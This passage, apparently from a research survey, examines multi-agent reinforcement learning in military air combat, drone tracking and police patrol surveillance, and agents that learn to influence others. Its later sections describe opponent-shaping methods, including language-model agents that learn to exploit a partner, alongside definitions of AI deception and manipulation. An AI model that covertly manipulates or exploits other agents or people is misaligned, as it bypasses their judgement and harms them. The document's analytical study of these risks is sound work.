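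Fu and Yang (2026) report a mission success rate of 88% in *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat*, similar to the figures above, but their system controls a single reconnaissance drone that tries to reach its destination undetected. The paper's several agents are networks inside that drone, each trained for a different situation, and a controller switches between them. The paper applies reinforcement learning to a military task but does not address learned coordination between machines.

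### What has flown

The best-known flights come from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Its Air Combat Evolution programme put an AI agent in control of the X-62A, a modified F-16, in dogfights against a crewed jet. In May 2024 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode in an AI-controlled F-16 as it pursued a crewed jet at more than 550 miles an hour (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). According to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, such mock dogfights are now routine, and combat beyond visual range is the next step.

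In July 2026 DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying an ordinary F-16 fitted with a conversion kit. A pilot stays on board and can take back control with a switch. DARPA does not say in the announcement how the agent learned. Shephard's *US pushes AI-controlled F-16s towards multi-aircraft autonomous combat* puts flights with several aircraft within 12 to 24 months. An agent trained for dogfights by self-play would count as MARL in Littman's sense, since two learners compete. But a single AI-flown jet does not show that a team of agents learned to cooperate.

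The European cases also each involved a single AI-controlled machine. In June 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab announced that an AI agent from the German company Helsing had flown a Gripen E fighter in trials of combat beyond visual range. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reported in September 2026 that a Swedish drone had chosen and bombed a target, relying on a map that a human had drawn. The drone's choice of target matters a great deal for the law on autonomous weapons, but only one drone was involved.

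The nearest public counterpart to the simulated teams is the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, which is developing uncrewed jets to fly alongside crewed fighters. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* (2026) describes a February test of one such jet with software from Collins Aerospace. In June, the defence company Shield AI (2026) announced a production contract for its own software, Hivemind. *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation* (Comoglio, 2026) relays the company's account that Hivemind flew several of the jets in formation on 26 October. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the jets also carried out tactics against aircraft beyond visual range. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative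 Combat Aircraft program* reports that one model in the programme has already fired a real missile at a digital target.

These accounts show that software coordinated several combat jets in the air, but not whether the software learned to do it. Formation flying is poor evidence of learning because it can be scripted. In the Brazilian simulation, Dantas and colleagues used a learned policy only for the engagement itself, and the rest of the controller, including formation flight, collision avoidance and the return to base, stayed scripted. A real system could well have the same mixture, and an observer watching it would find it hard to tell which parts were learned.

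Other tests leave the same uncertainty. Shield AI (2026) reported that Hivemind flew two Navy BQM-177A jets in a test in December 2025. An official quoted by NAVAIR (2026), the Navy's aviation command, called it the first mission flown by a fully autonomous aircraft beyond the sight of its remote operator. Defence Blog's *Shield AI tests autonomous swarm teaming in Oklahoma* describes another exercise in slightly more detail. Operators loaded mission plans before launch, and Hivemind then changed the flight paths and reorganised the formation as new instructions arrived. Either a learned policy or a conventional planner that recomputes its assignments could do that.

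The Pentagon also wants software that lets one person direct a fleet of different kinds of machine, which raises the separate problem of how much one operator can follow. It launched the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator as a challenge for industry on 13 January 2026, and reported progress on 19 November in an announcement relayed by Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). The announcement does not specify the coordination method, and the Pentagon says it will publish the results when the challenge ends. *US Air Force seeks ‘rapidly deployable’ drone swarms for base security* (Peck, 2026) describes a request for AI-controlled swarms, which is further evidence of demand but does not show that such a swarm works.

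*U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the command on 30 September 2026 to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. The command does not yet exist, and the Pentagon wants Congress to pass legislation to establish it. Vincent obtained an internal memo of 30 November that sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command's first operations (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). These plans tell us about money, staff and priorities, but they do not show whether future swarms will use MARL, written rules or something else.

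The Chinese academic papers are detailed but contain little about what the military has fielded. The two papers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences name no aircraft programme, military customer or flight test, and Liu and colleagues declare no external funding. Li and colleagues describe their laboratory's rule-based opponent as "industry-leading", so the work is probably more than a one-off exercise. Even so, the papers can't be taken as a description of how Chinese military swarms coordinate.

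To settle the matter for any of these programmes, a developer would have to disclose whether the machines trained together and on what reward.

### From the simulator to the air

A policy that wins in simulation may fail in a real aircraft. Training reinforces whatever earned reward in the simulator, including behaviour that worked only because the simulator was wrong. If a simulated radar always reports the correct distance, for example, the policy learns to rely on it, and then acts at the wrong time when a real radar's reports arrive a few seconds late. The mistake puts the aircraft in a situation that was rare in training, where the policy's next choice is likely to be worse. In a team, the error also spreads, because each aircraft learned to expect its teammates to behave as they did in the simulator.

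Researchers often call their simulators "high-fidelity", but the term has no fixed meaning. Liu and colleagues use it for a simulator built in their own laboratory, without comparing its output with flight data. Fu and Yang use it for a simulator in which the drone stays at a fixed altitude. Dantas and colleagues also use it, but acknowledge that their fights take place in a horizontal plane, that the policy has not run on aircraft hardware, and that nobody has checked the behaviour against real flights. Li and colleagues leave transfer to the real world for future work.

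This obstacle is much smaller for an air force than for most others. Data from real combat aircraft is costly and often classified, as Dantas and colleagues note, so outside researchers cannot easily correct their simulators. The US military can test agents in the converted F-16s and use the results to improve its models. Smaller groups have more to gain from the published papers but lack the means to do this.

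Jamming is a reason for militaries to want decentralised policies in the first place. An aircraft that acts on its own observations can carry on when the enemy cuts its link to the operator. Learned coordination can still depend on messages, though, as the two search drones show. Say drone A picks a zone at random and radios its choice, and drone B takes the other one. If jamming blocks a share $j$ of the messages and B then guesses, the expected reward is

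$$10(1-j) + 5j = 10 - 5j.$$

With half the messages lost, the pair earns 7.5 on average. A fixed convention of "A north, B south" earns 10 without messages, but an opponent who has seen it once knows where both drones will go. ACE-MAPPO does not depend on messages between jets, because each jet observes nothing that a teammate would have to send. The Brazilian agents share one view of the whole scene, and DRG-MAPPO's formula requires something similar, so both would probably perform worse if the data links failed.

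These policies need far less computing power than the AI models most people know. A network with 19 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and ten outputs has about 6,000 parameters, or adjustable numbers, and takes up about 25 kilobytes, so most drones could run it easily. A language model with seven billion parameters is roughly a million times larger.

Limited onboard memory is a serious constraint for large models, as the policy research organisation GovAI explains in *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*. General-purpose models can make complex decisions in context, but they are too slow for many drone tasks and have not proved reliable in variable conditions. The best of them need too much memory to fit on a drone. They could run on computers elsewhere, but the drone would then depend on a link that an enemy can jam. GovAI estimates that it will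 take at least one to three years before models as capable as today's best fit on board most drones, if current trends hold. That estimate covers only whether a drone could carry such a model, and good performance in combat would also need further progress in speed and skill.

GovAI also finds that smaller, narrower models respond quickly but cannot handle many complex battlefield decisions. This is true of MARL policies such as the ACE-MAPPO network, which can choose a turn instantly but cannot represent a hospital, a ceasefire or an order that was not in its training. A large model might be able to reason about all of these but answer too late. GovAI expects militaries to combine approaches, and a natural division would be for a large model to set the task and small policies to fly the aircraft. DRG-MAPPO already has two levels of this kind, though both are small networks trained for one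 scenario.

The difference in size also matters for oversight. The most widely fielded chips for running AI on drones are Nvidia's Jetsons, which GovAI says are also in use in China and Russia. Controls on such chips could slow general-purpose autonomy but would do little against a policy that runs on almost any processor, at least once the aircraft has another way to recognise what its sensors pick up.

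Adaptive opponents are the hardest problem to test for. None of the three air-combat projects reports a test like Littman's, in which a new challenger trains against a frozen policy. Dantas and colleagues trained against opponents that never change and warn that their policy may have overfitted to them. Li and colleagues do better by using a pool of opponents, but all of these opponents came from their own laboratory. A real enemy would come from outside that laboratory and have time to study the policy between battles.

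Militaries could respond by retraining often. Vincent reports that Hegseth wants the new command to link soldiers and engineers in fast cycles of adaptation. Frequent retraining would make a swarm harder to exploit, but each update would produce a new policy, and testers would have to check its behaviour again before anyone could rely on the old results.

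## Coordinated tracking and surveillance

Rescue drones need little alteration to watch people, and MARL can help coordinate where a team of drones looks next. Several research groups have shown this coordination in simulation. But most of what is known about AI surveillance in actual use concerns recognising people and combining data about them.

### What counts as surveillance

*The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew et al., 2023) defines surveillance broadly, as gathering or attending to data that someone can connect to other people. That would include a holiday photo with strangers in the background. A narrower definition, persistent observation of people that gives the watcher power over them, is more useful for judging drones and cameras. Observation is persistent if it continues over time, or if it leaves records that let the watcher connect one sighting with the next. The watcher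 has power if they can use what they learn to manage, pressure or punish people, even if they never do. Kalluri and colleagues cite work in surveillance studies that holds that the possibility of monitoring is enough to cause fear and self-censorship.

A wildfire patrol is persistent, but it watches a fire, so it remains neutral sensing unless the drones also film residents and the agency keeps the footage or passes it to the police. Drones searching for a missing hiker do look for a person, but she wants to be found and the search ends when they find her. The same flights could be the start of surveillance if the missing person is a woman hiding from a violent husband who has persuaded a drone club to look for her. Tracking a protest clearly meets the definition of surveillance, since police can follow marchers for hours, identify them later and arrest them. It is surveillance whether or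 not it is lawful, even if a court has approved it. Many surveillance laws have exemptions for national security.

The vocabulary of MARL papers is a poor guide to whether a system could be used for surveillance. *DSGN* (Zhang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) uses "surveillance" for robots that keep revisiting points on a map. In *Hierarchical Lead Critic based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a task called "Surveillance" has agents spread out around an abstract target. *Cooperative Informative Sensing for Monitoring Dynamic Indoor Environments via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Sato and colleagues, 2026) mostly uses the word "monitoring", but its robots keep a running record of where each person in a building was last seen. The stated purposes are facility management, safety and better use of space. An employer could use the same system to learn who spends time with whom,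 which would be surveillance.

### What coordination adds to recognition

Recognition software can identify a person or object only if a camera has captured it. The simplest way for drones to coordinate is to divide an area, so that two of them don't film the same street. Developers can build this into the reward. In *Submodular Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Effective Online Distributed Task Allocation* (2026), each target counts only through the agent closest to it, so a second drone following the same target from further away adds nothing to the team's reward.

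Coordination also lets a team of drones follow a target for longer than one battery lasts. *Continuous Marine Tracking via Autonomous UAV Handoff* (2025) describes a relay in which one drone sends the target's live position to a second, which flies there and takes over, and the first returns to base. The target in the test footage is a shark. Following a person through a city this way would also require the second drone to pick that person out of a crowd.

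Tracking a target from several viewpoints helps when something blocks one of them. In a demonstration in *AirSimAG* (2026), a simulation platform, a ground robot keeps following a target that has passed under a bridge and out of the drone's sight. The paper lists both surveillance and search and rescue as applications. Suppose buildings block each camera's view 30% of the time. If the blockages are independent, two cameras both lose the target 9% of the time, and three cameras all lose it 2.7% of the time. Two drones hovering side by side gain almost nothing, because the same building blocks both. The benefit therefore depends on the drones' relative positions, which a policy can learn to coordinate.

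In pursuit, the team tries to surround the target as well as watch it. Zhang and colleagues count a target as contained when at least three robots are close to it and fairly evenly spaced around it. Their simulated targets move faster than the robots, so no robot could catch one by chasing it alone. *Online Planning for Multi-UAV Pursuit-Evasion in Unknown Environments Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that its policy achieved capture rates near 100% in simulation and then ran without retraining on real Crazyflie quadrotors, which are very small drones.

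Engineers can do much of this tracking and surveillance without MARL. *Decision-Theoretic Coordination and Control for Active Multi-Camera Surveillance* (2012) coordinates a network of moving cameras by planning under uncertainty. *Visibility-Aware Cooperative Tracking with Decentralized LiDAR-Based Aerial Swarms* (2025) uses motion planning to keep a single uncooperative target in sight. MARL therefore adds capability only to the extent that it outperforms such methods.

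### How much learning helps

Lee and colleagues used MAPPO to train five simulated robots to keep track of 20 people on a floor of 12 rooms. The team stores each person's last known position, and its reward is the size of the change in that record. If the robots last saw someone at (10, 5) and now find them at (16, 9), the coordinates have changed by 6 and 4, so the team's reward is 10, subject to a cap. The robots thus learn to look for the people whose positions have changed most since a robot last saw them.

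With three to five robots, the learned policy had a lower tracking error than fixed cameras, random patrols and two conventional route-planning methods. It also had the lowest error in counting people per zone and in estimating movement between zones. Adding robots beyond about five helped little, and with eight or more, well-placed fixed cameras did better. A city that already has extensive camera coverage would probably gain less from such a policy than someone with a few drones and no infrastructure.

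Ci, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Proactive Multi-Camera Collaboration For 3D Human Pose Estimation*, used MARL to steer cameras through simulated crowds. The cameras had to reconstruct one person's posture while up to five others walked in the way. A shared reward causes the lazy-agent problem here, because a camera with a blocked view is paid as much as the others. Ci and colleagues instead base each camera's reward on its contribution, using the Shapley value from game theory:

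$$\varphi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[r(S \cup \{i\}) - r(S)\big].$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ cameras, $S$ is any group that leaves out camera $i$, and $r(S)$ scores the accuracy that this group achieves alone. The formula averages how much camera $i$ improves every group it could join. Suppose two cameras with clear views score 0.9 together, either scores 0.3 with a blocked third camera, and all three score 0.8. One camera alone scores 0 because reconstruction needs two views. A shared reward would give each camera 0.8. Ci and colleagues instead multiply each camera's average contribution by $n$, which gives the clear cameras 1.1 each and the blocked one 0.2, so training pushes the blocked camera to move.

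The three moving cameras located the person's joints with an average error of 56.7 millimetres, against 122.4 for three fixed cameras. They were also more accurate than five fixed cameras. But a simple hand-written rule that kept the cameras in a triangle around the person reached 70.0 millimetres, which is about four-fifths of the improvement over fixed cameras, without any learned coordination. Standard MAPPO with a shared reward reached 71.6.

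Learning may help more with larger teams. Zhang and colleagues trained teams of up to 15 robots against four targets, then tested them with as many as 77 robots against 19. In the largest group of tests, their method, which learned when to switch between searching and surrounding, contained every target without a collision in 75% of runs. A variant that switched by a hand-written rule did so in 40%. Giving both tasks equal weight at all times also achieved 75%, so the learned switch was not essential there. Switching mattered more in a separate test with three robots, in which a target appeared partway through the search. The learned switch and the hand-written rule both succeeded every time, while equal weighting almost never did.

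Zhang and colleagues' policy does not depend on whether a target is a boat, an animal or a person. Their paper mentions perimeter security, environmental monitoring and fishing fleets. *Cooperative Search and Track of Rogue Drones using Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Valianti, Malialis and colleagues, 2025) applies the same kind of search and tracking to drones that threaten critical infrastructure.

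*Cooperative Patrol Routing* (Palma-Borda, Guzmán and Belmonte, 2025) presents a patrol planner designed explicitly for police work in three districts of Málaga. The agents are simulated human patrols on an eight-hour shift, rewarded for visiting places with a lot of recorded crime and for varying their routes. In one district, five patrols starting at the places with the most crime reached 99.9% of the most crime-prone 3% of locations. A greedy method, in which each patrol always moves to the neighbouring place with the most crime, reached 76%.

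The planner exposes residents of some streets to repeated observation by officers who can arrest them, so it fits the definition of surveillance as applied to a group, even though it follows no individual. Recorded crime depends partly on where officers have looked before, especially for drug offences, which are among the most common in the Málaga data. A policy trained on those records could keep sending patrols to the same streets. The code is public but the crime data is confidential, so outsiders can inspect the method but cannot check the results for Málaga.

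More patrols did not always help. In another district, where patrols started at random locations and could see only their immediate surroundings, five patrols reached 85.1% of the most crime-prone locations, while ten reached 38.9%. The reward penalised each patrol for covering too little, even when others had already covered the important locations. For the largest district, Palma-Borda and colleagues had to reduce the penalty and increase the reward for exploring before training worked well.

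The tracking studies also leave out much of the difficulty of following real people. In Lee and colleagues' simulation, the software is given each person's identity. Ci and colleagues' system recognises people from a catalogue, compiled in advance, of everyone who will appear. Police watching a crowd of strangers would need recognition software that works without such a catalogue, and that software comes from computer vision. Ci and colleagues also assume that messages between cameras always arrive. In *Multi-AUV Ad-hoc Networks-Based Multi-Target Tracking Based on Scene-Adaptive Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a study of underwater vehicles, accuracy fell from 86.4% to 65.1% when 40% of messages were lost.

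### From computer-vision papers to patents

Kalluri and colleagues traced how computer-vision research reaches surveillance technology. They linked more than 19,000 papers published from 1990 to 2020 at CVPR, the field's leading conference, to more than 23,000 patents that cite them. A team of six read 100 of the papers and 100 of the patents closely. Of these 200 documents, 90% described extracting data about humans, 68% dealt with human bodies or body parts such as faces, and only 1% were solely about non-human data. The study later appeared in *Nature*, and a press release from Nature Asia gives separate figures of 90% for papers and 86% for patents.

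For the full collection, the researchers used software to find patents containing at least one word from a list of surveillance terms. Of the 1990s papers cited by any patent, 50% were cited by at least one of these surveillance patents. The share was 79% for papers from the 2010s, and the number of papers cited by surveillance patents had grown more than fivefold. At 74% of institutions with at least ten papers cited by patents, most of those papers were cited by surveillance patents.

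The close reading also found papers whose wording hides that people are among their subjects. Some define "objects" to include people and then refer only to objects. One paper on classifying objects never mentions humans in its text, but small print in a figure lists "person sitting" among its classes. A reviewer searching for words like "surveillance" would miss such papers.

This is good evidence that surveillance is a common and openly stated application of computer vision, not just a use that outsiders find for it later. It is weaker evidence about products, because a patent may cite a paper without depending on it, mention surveillance in a long list of possible uses, or never lead to a product. The 79% covers only papers that patents cited, so it is not the share of all computer-vision research that feeds surveillance. Extracting data about humans is also a much broader category than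 surveillance, since it includes software that analyses an athlete's movements.

Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham (2022) reported a far lower figure in *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations*. They found that only 5.5% of about 260,000 computer-vision papers from 2015 to 2019 addressed any of six tasks, including face recognition, crowd counting and recognising the same person across different images. The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. Acharya and colleagues counted papers by the tasks they set out to address, and deliberately excluded general tasks such as detecting objects, which were by far the most common. Kalluri and colleagues followed papers to later patents, where a general method for detecting objects can become a way to detect people. A count of research topics can therefore greatly understate later surveillance use.

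Neither study counted MARL papers, and there are reasons to expect a different result for them. Computer vision research routinely uses images of people, whereas a MARL policy often receives only positions and speeds. A company patenting a surveillance drone might cite the research behind its face recognition and use ordinary route planning for the flight. MARL work also appears largely at machine-learning and robotics conferences, which the CVPR collection does not cover. An estimate for MARL would require a sample of MARL papers and the patents that cite them, and a reading of enough of those patents to see whether they track people and whether they use the learned coordination.

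### Systems in use and systems on paper

In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue that the debate on dual-use AI concentrates on the wrong dangers. It mostly concerns whether foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and image generators, could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But armed forces already use AI for intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance, with lethal consequences for civilians. Khlaaf and colleagues cite reporting on three Israeli systems, Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, which used personal data to support targeting in Gaza. They describe the systems' predictions as error-prone and link them to a high civilian death toll.

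Most of their examples of foundation models in the same role were proposals or sales pitches when they wrote. The table lists these separately from systems in use and from the MARL studies.

| System or study | Function | Status as described |
|---|---|---|
| **Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy** | Supporting military targeting with personal data | In use in Gaza |
| **Integrated Joint Operations Platform** | Monitoring Uyghurs in Xinjiang, including by facial recognition | Reportedly in use, according to Acharya and colleagues |
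| **DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator** | Making images to help Pentagon computers recognise battlefield conditions | Proposed |
| **Primer Technologies' platform** | Writing targeting reports from public sources | Advertised |
| **Learned pursuit with quadrotors** | Catching a moving target | Tested on small real drones |
| **Lee, Ci, Zhang, Palma-Borda and their colleagues** | Tracking, containment and patrol planning | Simulation |

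Neither Khlaaf and colleagues nor Acharya and colleagues describe learned coordination in the systems now in use. These systems can do serious harm without it if they collect enough data about people and someone acts on the output.

Work on preventing weapons of mass destruction is justified even while the risk is hypothetical, because a single engineered pathogen might kill far more people than any targeting system, and waiting for a documented case would mean waiting too long. But this doesn't justify neglecting present risks, since governments can examine both.

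A more damaging objection is that the proposed remedy would not have stopped the three Israeli systems. Khlaaf and colleagues want policymakers to consider removing personal data from the training of commercial foundation models and separating those models from military systems, but they acknowledge that the Israeli systems are not foundation models. They argue that these systems set a precedent that foundation models could spread, because the commercial models were trained on personal data and are widely available. This warning is plausible, but the Gaza cases support it only indirectly.

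The remedy would do even less about MARL. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that AI systems are distinguished by the data they learn from rather than by how they learn. Their argument fits a model trained on scraped photographs and profiles, but Lee and colleagues trained their robots entirely on invented people walking through invented buildings, so the resulting policy contains no personal data to remove. Personal data would enter only when an operator connected the robots to real cameras and a way of telling people apart.

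## Learning to influence other agents and people

Tracking policies are rewarded only for keeping a target in view, but other MARL research trains agents to change what others do. The evidence that this works is strong for simple learning programs and weaker for people. For whole populations, there is mainly a warning rather than evidence, and it concerns language models more than MARL.

### What counts as manipulation

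Influence is the broadest term, and covers any change that one agent causes in what another does, believes or wants. Steering is influence towards a chosen outcome. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes deception as intentionally giving someone a belief that the deceiver thinks is false. This doesn't require a lie. For example, someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane can talk about real crashes to make flying seem more dangerous than it is. Manipulation, which includes deception, is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement, usually covertly.

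Researchers have no agreed test for manipulation by AI systems. Carroll and colleagues sort the existing proposals by four properties:

- A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward during training. One way to look for it is to draw causes and effects as a diagram and check whether a path from the system's actions to its reward runs through a person.
- Intent means that the system plans around its effect on people and doesn't just hit on it by chance. A possible test is to change the circumstances and see whether the system adapts to keep its influence.
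- Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Influence that people know about and agree to is persuasion. If they know about it and don't agree, it is coercion.
- Harm means that people end up worse off than they would have been without the influence.

A traffic signal run by a MARL policy that is rewarded for shorter queues has an incentive to influence drivers. That incentive alone does not make the signal manipulative, because drivers can see the light and know what it is for. A red light is closer to coercion, since drivers must stop whether they agree or not, but hardly anyone minds. The signal would be manipulative if the policy learned that drivers abandon a street after three long reds and held the light red to get rid of them, because the drivers would not know that the delay was meant to make them leave.

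A decoy drone that flies like a bomber to attract missiles deceives a radar operator who believes it is a bomber. If an automated tracker picks the targets, the decoy exploits no person's judgement, so "steering" is a better word than "deception". The choice of word doesn't determine whether using the decoy is wrong.

In a covert persuasion campaign, a few hundred accounts might pose as residents who oppose a new bridge. Even if every post were true, the campaign would deceive readers about who is speaking and how many of them there are. If a ferry company posted the same messages under its own name, that would be ordinary persuasion.

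Harm is the hardest of the four properties to apply, because people's views change anyway and many of the changes are good for them. Some researchers therefore leave it out and count all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that this definition would include a program that chooses maths exercises, since its purpose is to change what students believe.

Most experiments on learned influence involve only programs, which don't have judgement that can be bypassed the way a person's can. When researchers write that one program "exploits" another, they mean that it gains at the other's expense.

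### Shaping how another agent learns

In opponent shaping, an agent tries to steer how another agent learns. The standard test is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. Each player loses 1 point if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the cooperator loses 3. In any single round, a player always loses 1 point less by defecting, yet both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

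A naive learner treats its opponent as a fixed part of the environment. Write $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ for the adjustable numbers in the two agents' policies, and $V_1$ and $V_2$ for their expected total rewards. The naive learner moves $\theta_1$ in whatever direction raises $V_1$ against the current $\theta_2$. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed a method called LOLA that looks one step further. It assumes that the opponent is about to take a naive step of its own, $\Delta\theta_2 = \eta \nabla_{\theta_2} V_2$, and tries to raise $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2)$. The resulting update is

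$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 + \delta\, \nabla_{\theta_1} V_1 + \delta\eta\, \big(\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1\big)^{\top} \nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2,$$

where $\delta$ and $\eta$ are the two agents' step sizes. The term with $\delta$ alone is ordinary learning. In the last term, $\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1$ measures how much the agent would gain from a change in its opponent's policy, and the mixed derivative measures how far the agent's own policy can redirect the opponent's learning. The agent accepts a lower reward now if that turns the opponent's next step in its favour.

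In a single round the last term is zero, because defecting saves the opponent 1 whatever the agent does. Repetition changes this. Suppose the shaping agent cooperates with probability $a$ if its partner cooperated in the previous round, and with probability $b$ if the partner defected. The partner is a naive learner that simply cooperates with probability $q$. Over many rounds, the shaper cooperates with probability $p = b + (a-b)q$, and the average rewards are

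$$V_1 = -2 - p + 2q, \qquad V_2 = -2 - q + 2p.$$

The slope of $V_2$ with respect to $q$ is $2(a-b) - 1$, so the partner learns to cooperate once $a$ exceeds $b$ by more than a half, that is, when the shaper responds strongly enough to what the partner does. LOLA's extra term pushes $a$ up and $b$ down. With $\delta = 0.1$, $\eta = 0.2$ and every probability starting at 0.5, the two agents develop as follows.

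| Updates | $a$ | $b$ | $q$ | Shaper's reward | Partner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −1.50 | −1.50 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.12 | −1.84 | −1.96 |
| 9 | 0.78 | 0 | 0.59 | −1.28 | −1.67 |
| 17 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | −0.50 | −2.00 |

At first the partner drifts towards defection and both lose. By the fourth update the shaper never cooperates after a defection, and the partner has started to learn that cooperating raises its payoff. After 17 updates the partner always cooperates and the shaper cooperates half the time. This leaves the shaper better off than under mutual cooperation and the partner no better off than under mutual defection. Then $a$ falls below a half, the partner starts to defect again, and their behaviour keeps cycling. Two naive learners with the same starting point and step sizes end up defecting, scoring −2 each.

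The partner in this example can't retaliate, because $q$ doesn't depend on what the shaper did. Foerster and colleagues let both sides respond to the previous round. Pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round, and pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06. The LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. When LOLA played a naive learner, LOLA scored −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54, so the naive learner also did better than it would have against another naive learner.

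The basic version of LOLA needs access to the opponent's parameters and looks only one learning step ahead. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) overcomes the second limit by treating a series of matches as one larger game. On each move of the larger game, its method, M-FOS, chooses a policy for a whole match, and the opponent then updates. The reward for M-FOS is the total over 100 such updates, and standard reinforcement learning can train it without a formula for how the opponent learns.

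M-FOS scored −0.51 against a naive learner, which scored −2.14, worse than it would have under permanent mutual defection. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner cooperated, then alternated between outright defection and a milder policy that made cooperating worthwhile again. The learner always adapted too late and swung between cooperating and defecting. M-FOS had access to the learner's policy in this game, which a real adversary usually wouldn't. In the Coin Game, a small grid world where players can take each other's coins, M-FOS observed only past play but still scored 44.26, while a learner trained with PPO scored −24.62.

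Lu and colleagues also report that M-FOS beat LOLA, scoring −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09, but that result depended on the training method. They trained M-FOS with both PPO and a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best of many random variations, and reported the better result. The PPO version scored −1.03, practically level with LOLA's −1.02.

Shaping can go badly wrong when both sides do it. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and in this version each receives −100 if they crash. LOLA tended to go straight to make the other driver swerve, which worked against most learners, but two LOLA agents playing each other averaged −85.96. If two armies both relied on agents of this kind, that result would matter more than any of the wins.

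A method from November 2026 removes the need to see the opponent's policy. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, trained a network to serve as the agent's learning rule. The rule, called DUOS, uses only the agent's own payoffs and policy and both sides' moves. Against DUOS in the prisoner's dilemma, a naive learner went from cooperating in about half the rounds to cooperating in 92.9%, while DUOS itself cooperated in 16.4%. When the researchers replayed the matches with DUOS's final policy fixed from the start, the learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. This is a good control because it shows that the changes in DUOS's policy produced the cooperation, which the final policy alone could not have done. Two copies of DUOS cooperated with each other almost all the time.

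All the tests of DUOS had two players, and in the Coin Game it did not learn shaping. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes another method, Advantage Alignment, as working with more than two agents and with much richer observations. But Lee, Wang and colleagues excluded Advantage Alignment from their tournament because it failed their reproduction check. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) presents a method for shaping opponents' beliefs instead of shaping their policies directly. The method improved behaviour in some controlled games, but in richer games with hidden roles its results were sensitive to details of the training. So far, shaping is well established only in small games.

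Language models can also learn to influence how other agents learn. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) used two copies of Gemma 2, a small open model with two billion parameters. One copy updated after every 20-round game, while the other, the shaper, updated only after its opponent had updated five times. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma where mutual defection gives each player 1 point, the shaper averaged 3.96 points per round and its opponent 0.10. In Stag Hunt, where both players gain most if they trust each other, each player averaged 1.30 points without a shaper and 3.96 with one.

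The models in these experiments could answer only with single letters, so they couldn't argue, promise or lie. Their weights also changed between games. A chatbot with fixed weights can adapt to what it reads during a conversation, but it doesn't learn in that way. The risk Garcia Segura and colleagues point to is greatest for models that keep training on their interactions with others.

Opponent shaping works by influencing how other agents learn, so it cannot shape a policy that never changes. Lu and colleagues suggest that M-FOS could one day shape trading models, recommendation systems and "any system trained on real-world data". *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) includes M-FOS among its case studies because the attacker needs no inside access to the opponent's learning rule. The Pentagon wants to retrain its drones frequently, which would turn a swarm into a learner that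 could be shaped. An enemy could then choose its behaviour in one battle partly to influence what the swarm learns from it. This is an inference from small games, and nobody has published a test of it.

### Rewards for having an effect

A designer can also pay agents directly for influence. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave agent $k$ the reward $\alpha e + \beta c$. Here $e$ is the ordinary reward from the task, $c$ measures influence, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set their weights. The influence reward is

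$$c_k = \sum_{j \neq k} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\, p(a_j \mid a_k, s_j)\ \big\|\ p(a_j \mid s_j)\,\big].$$

The first distribution inside the brackets gives the probabilities of agent $j$'s actions $a_j$ in situation $s_j$, given what agent $k$ has just done. The second averages these probabilities over everything $k$ might have done instead. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two distributions are, and is zero if they are the same.

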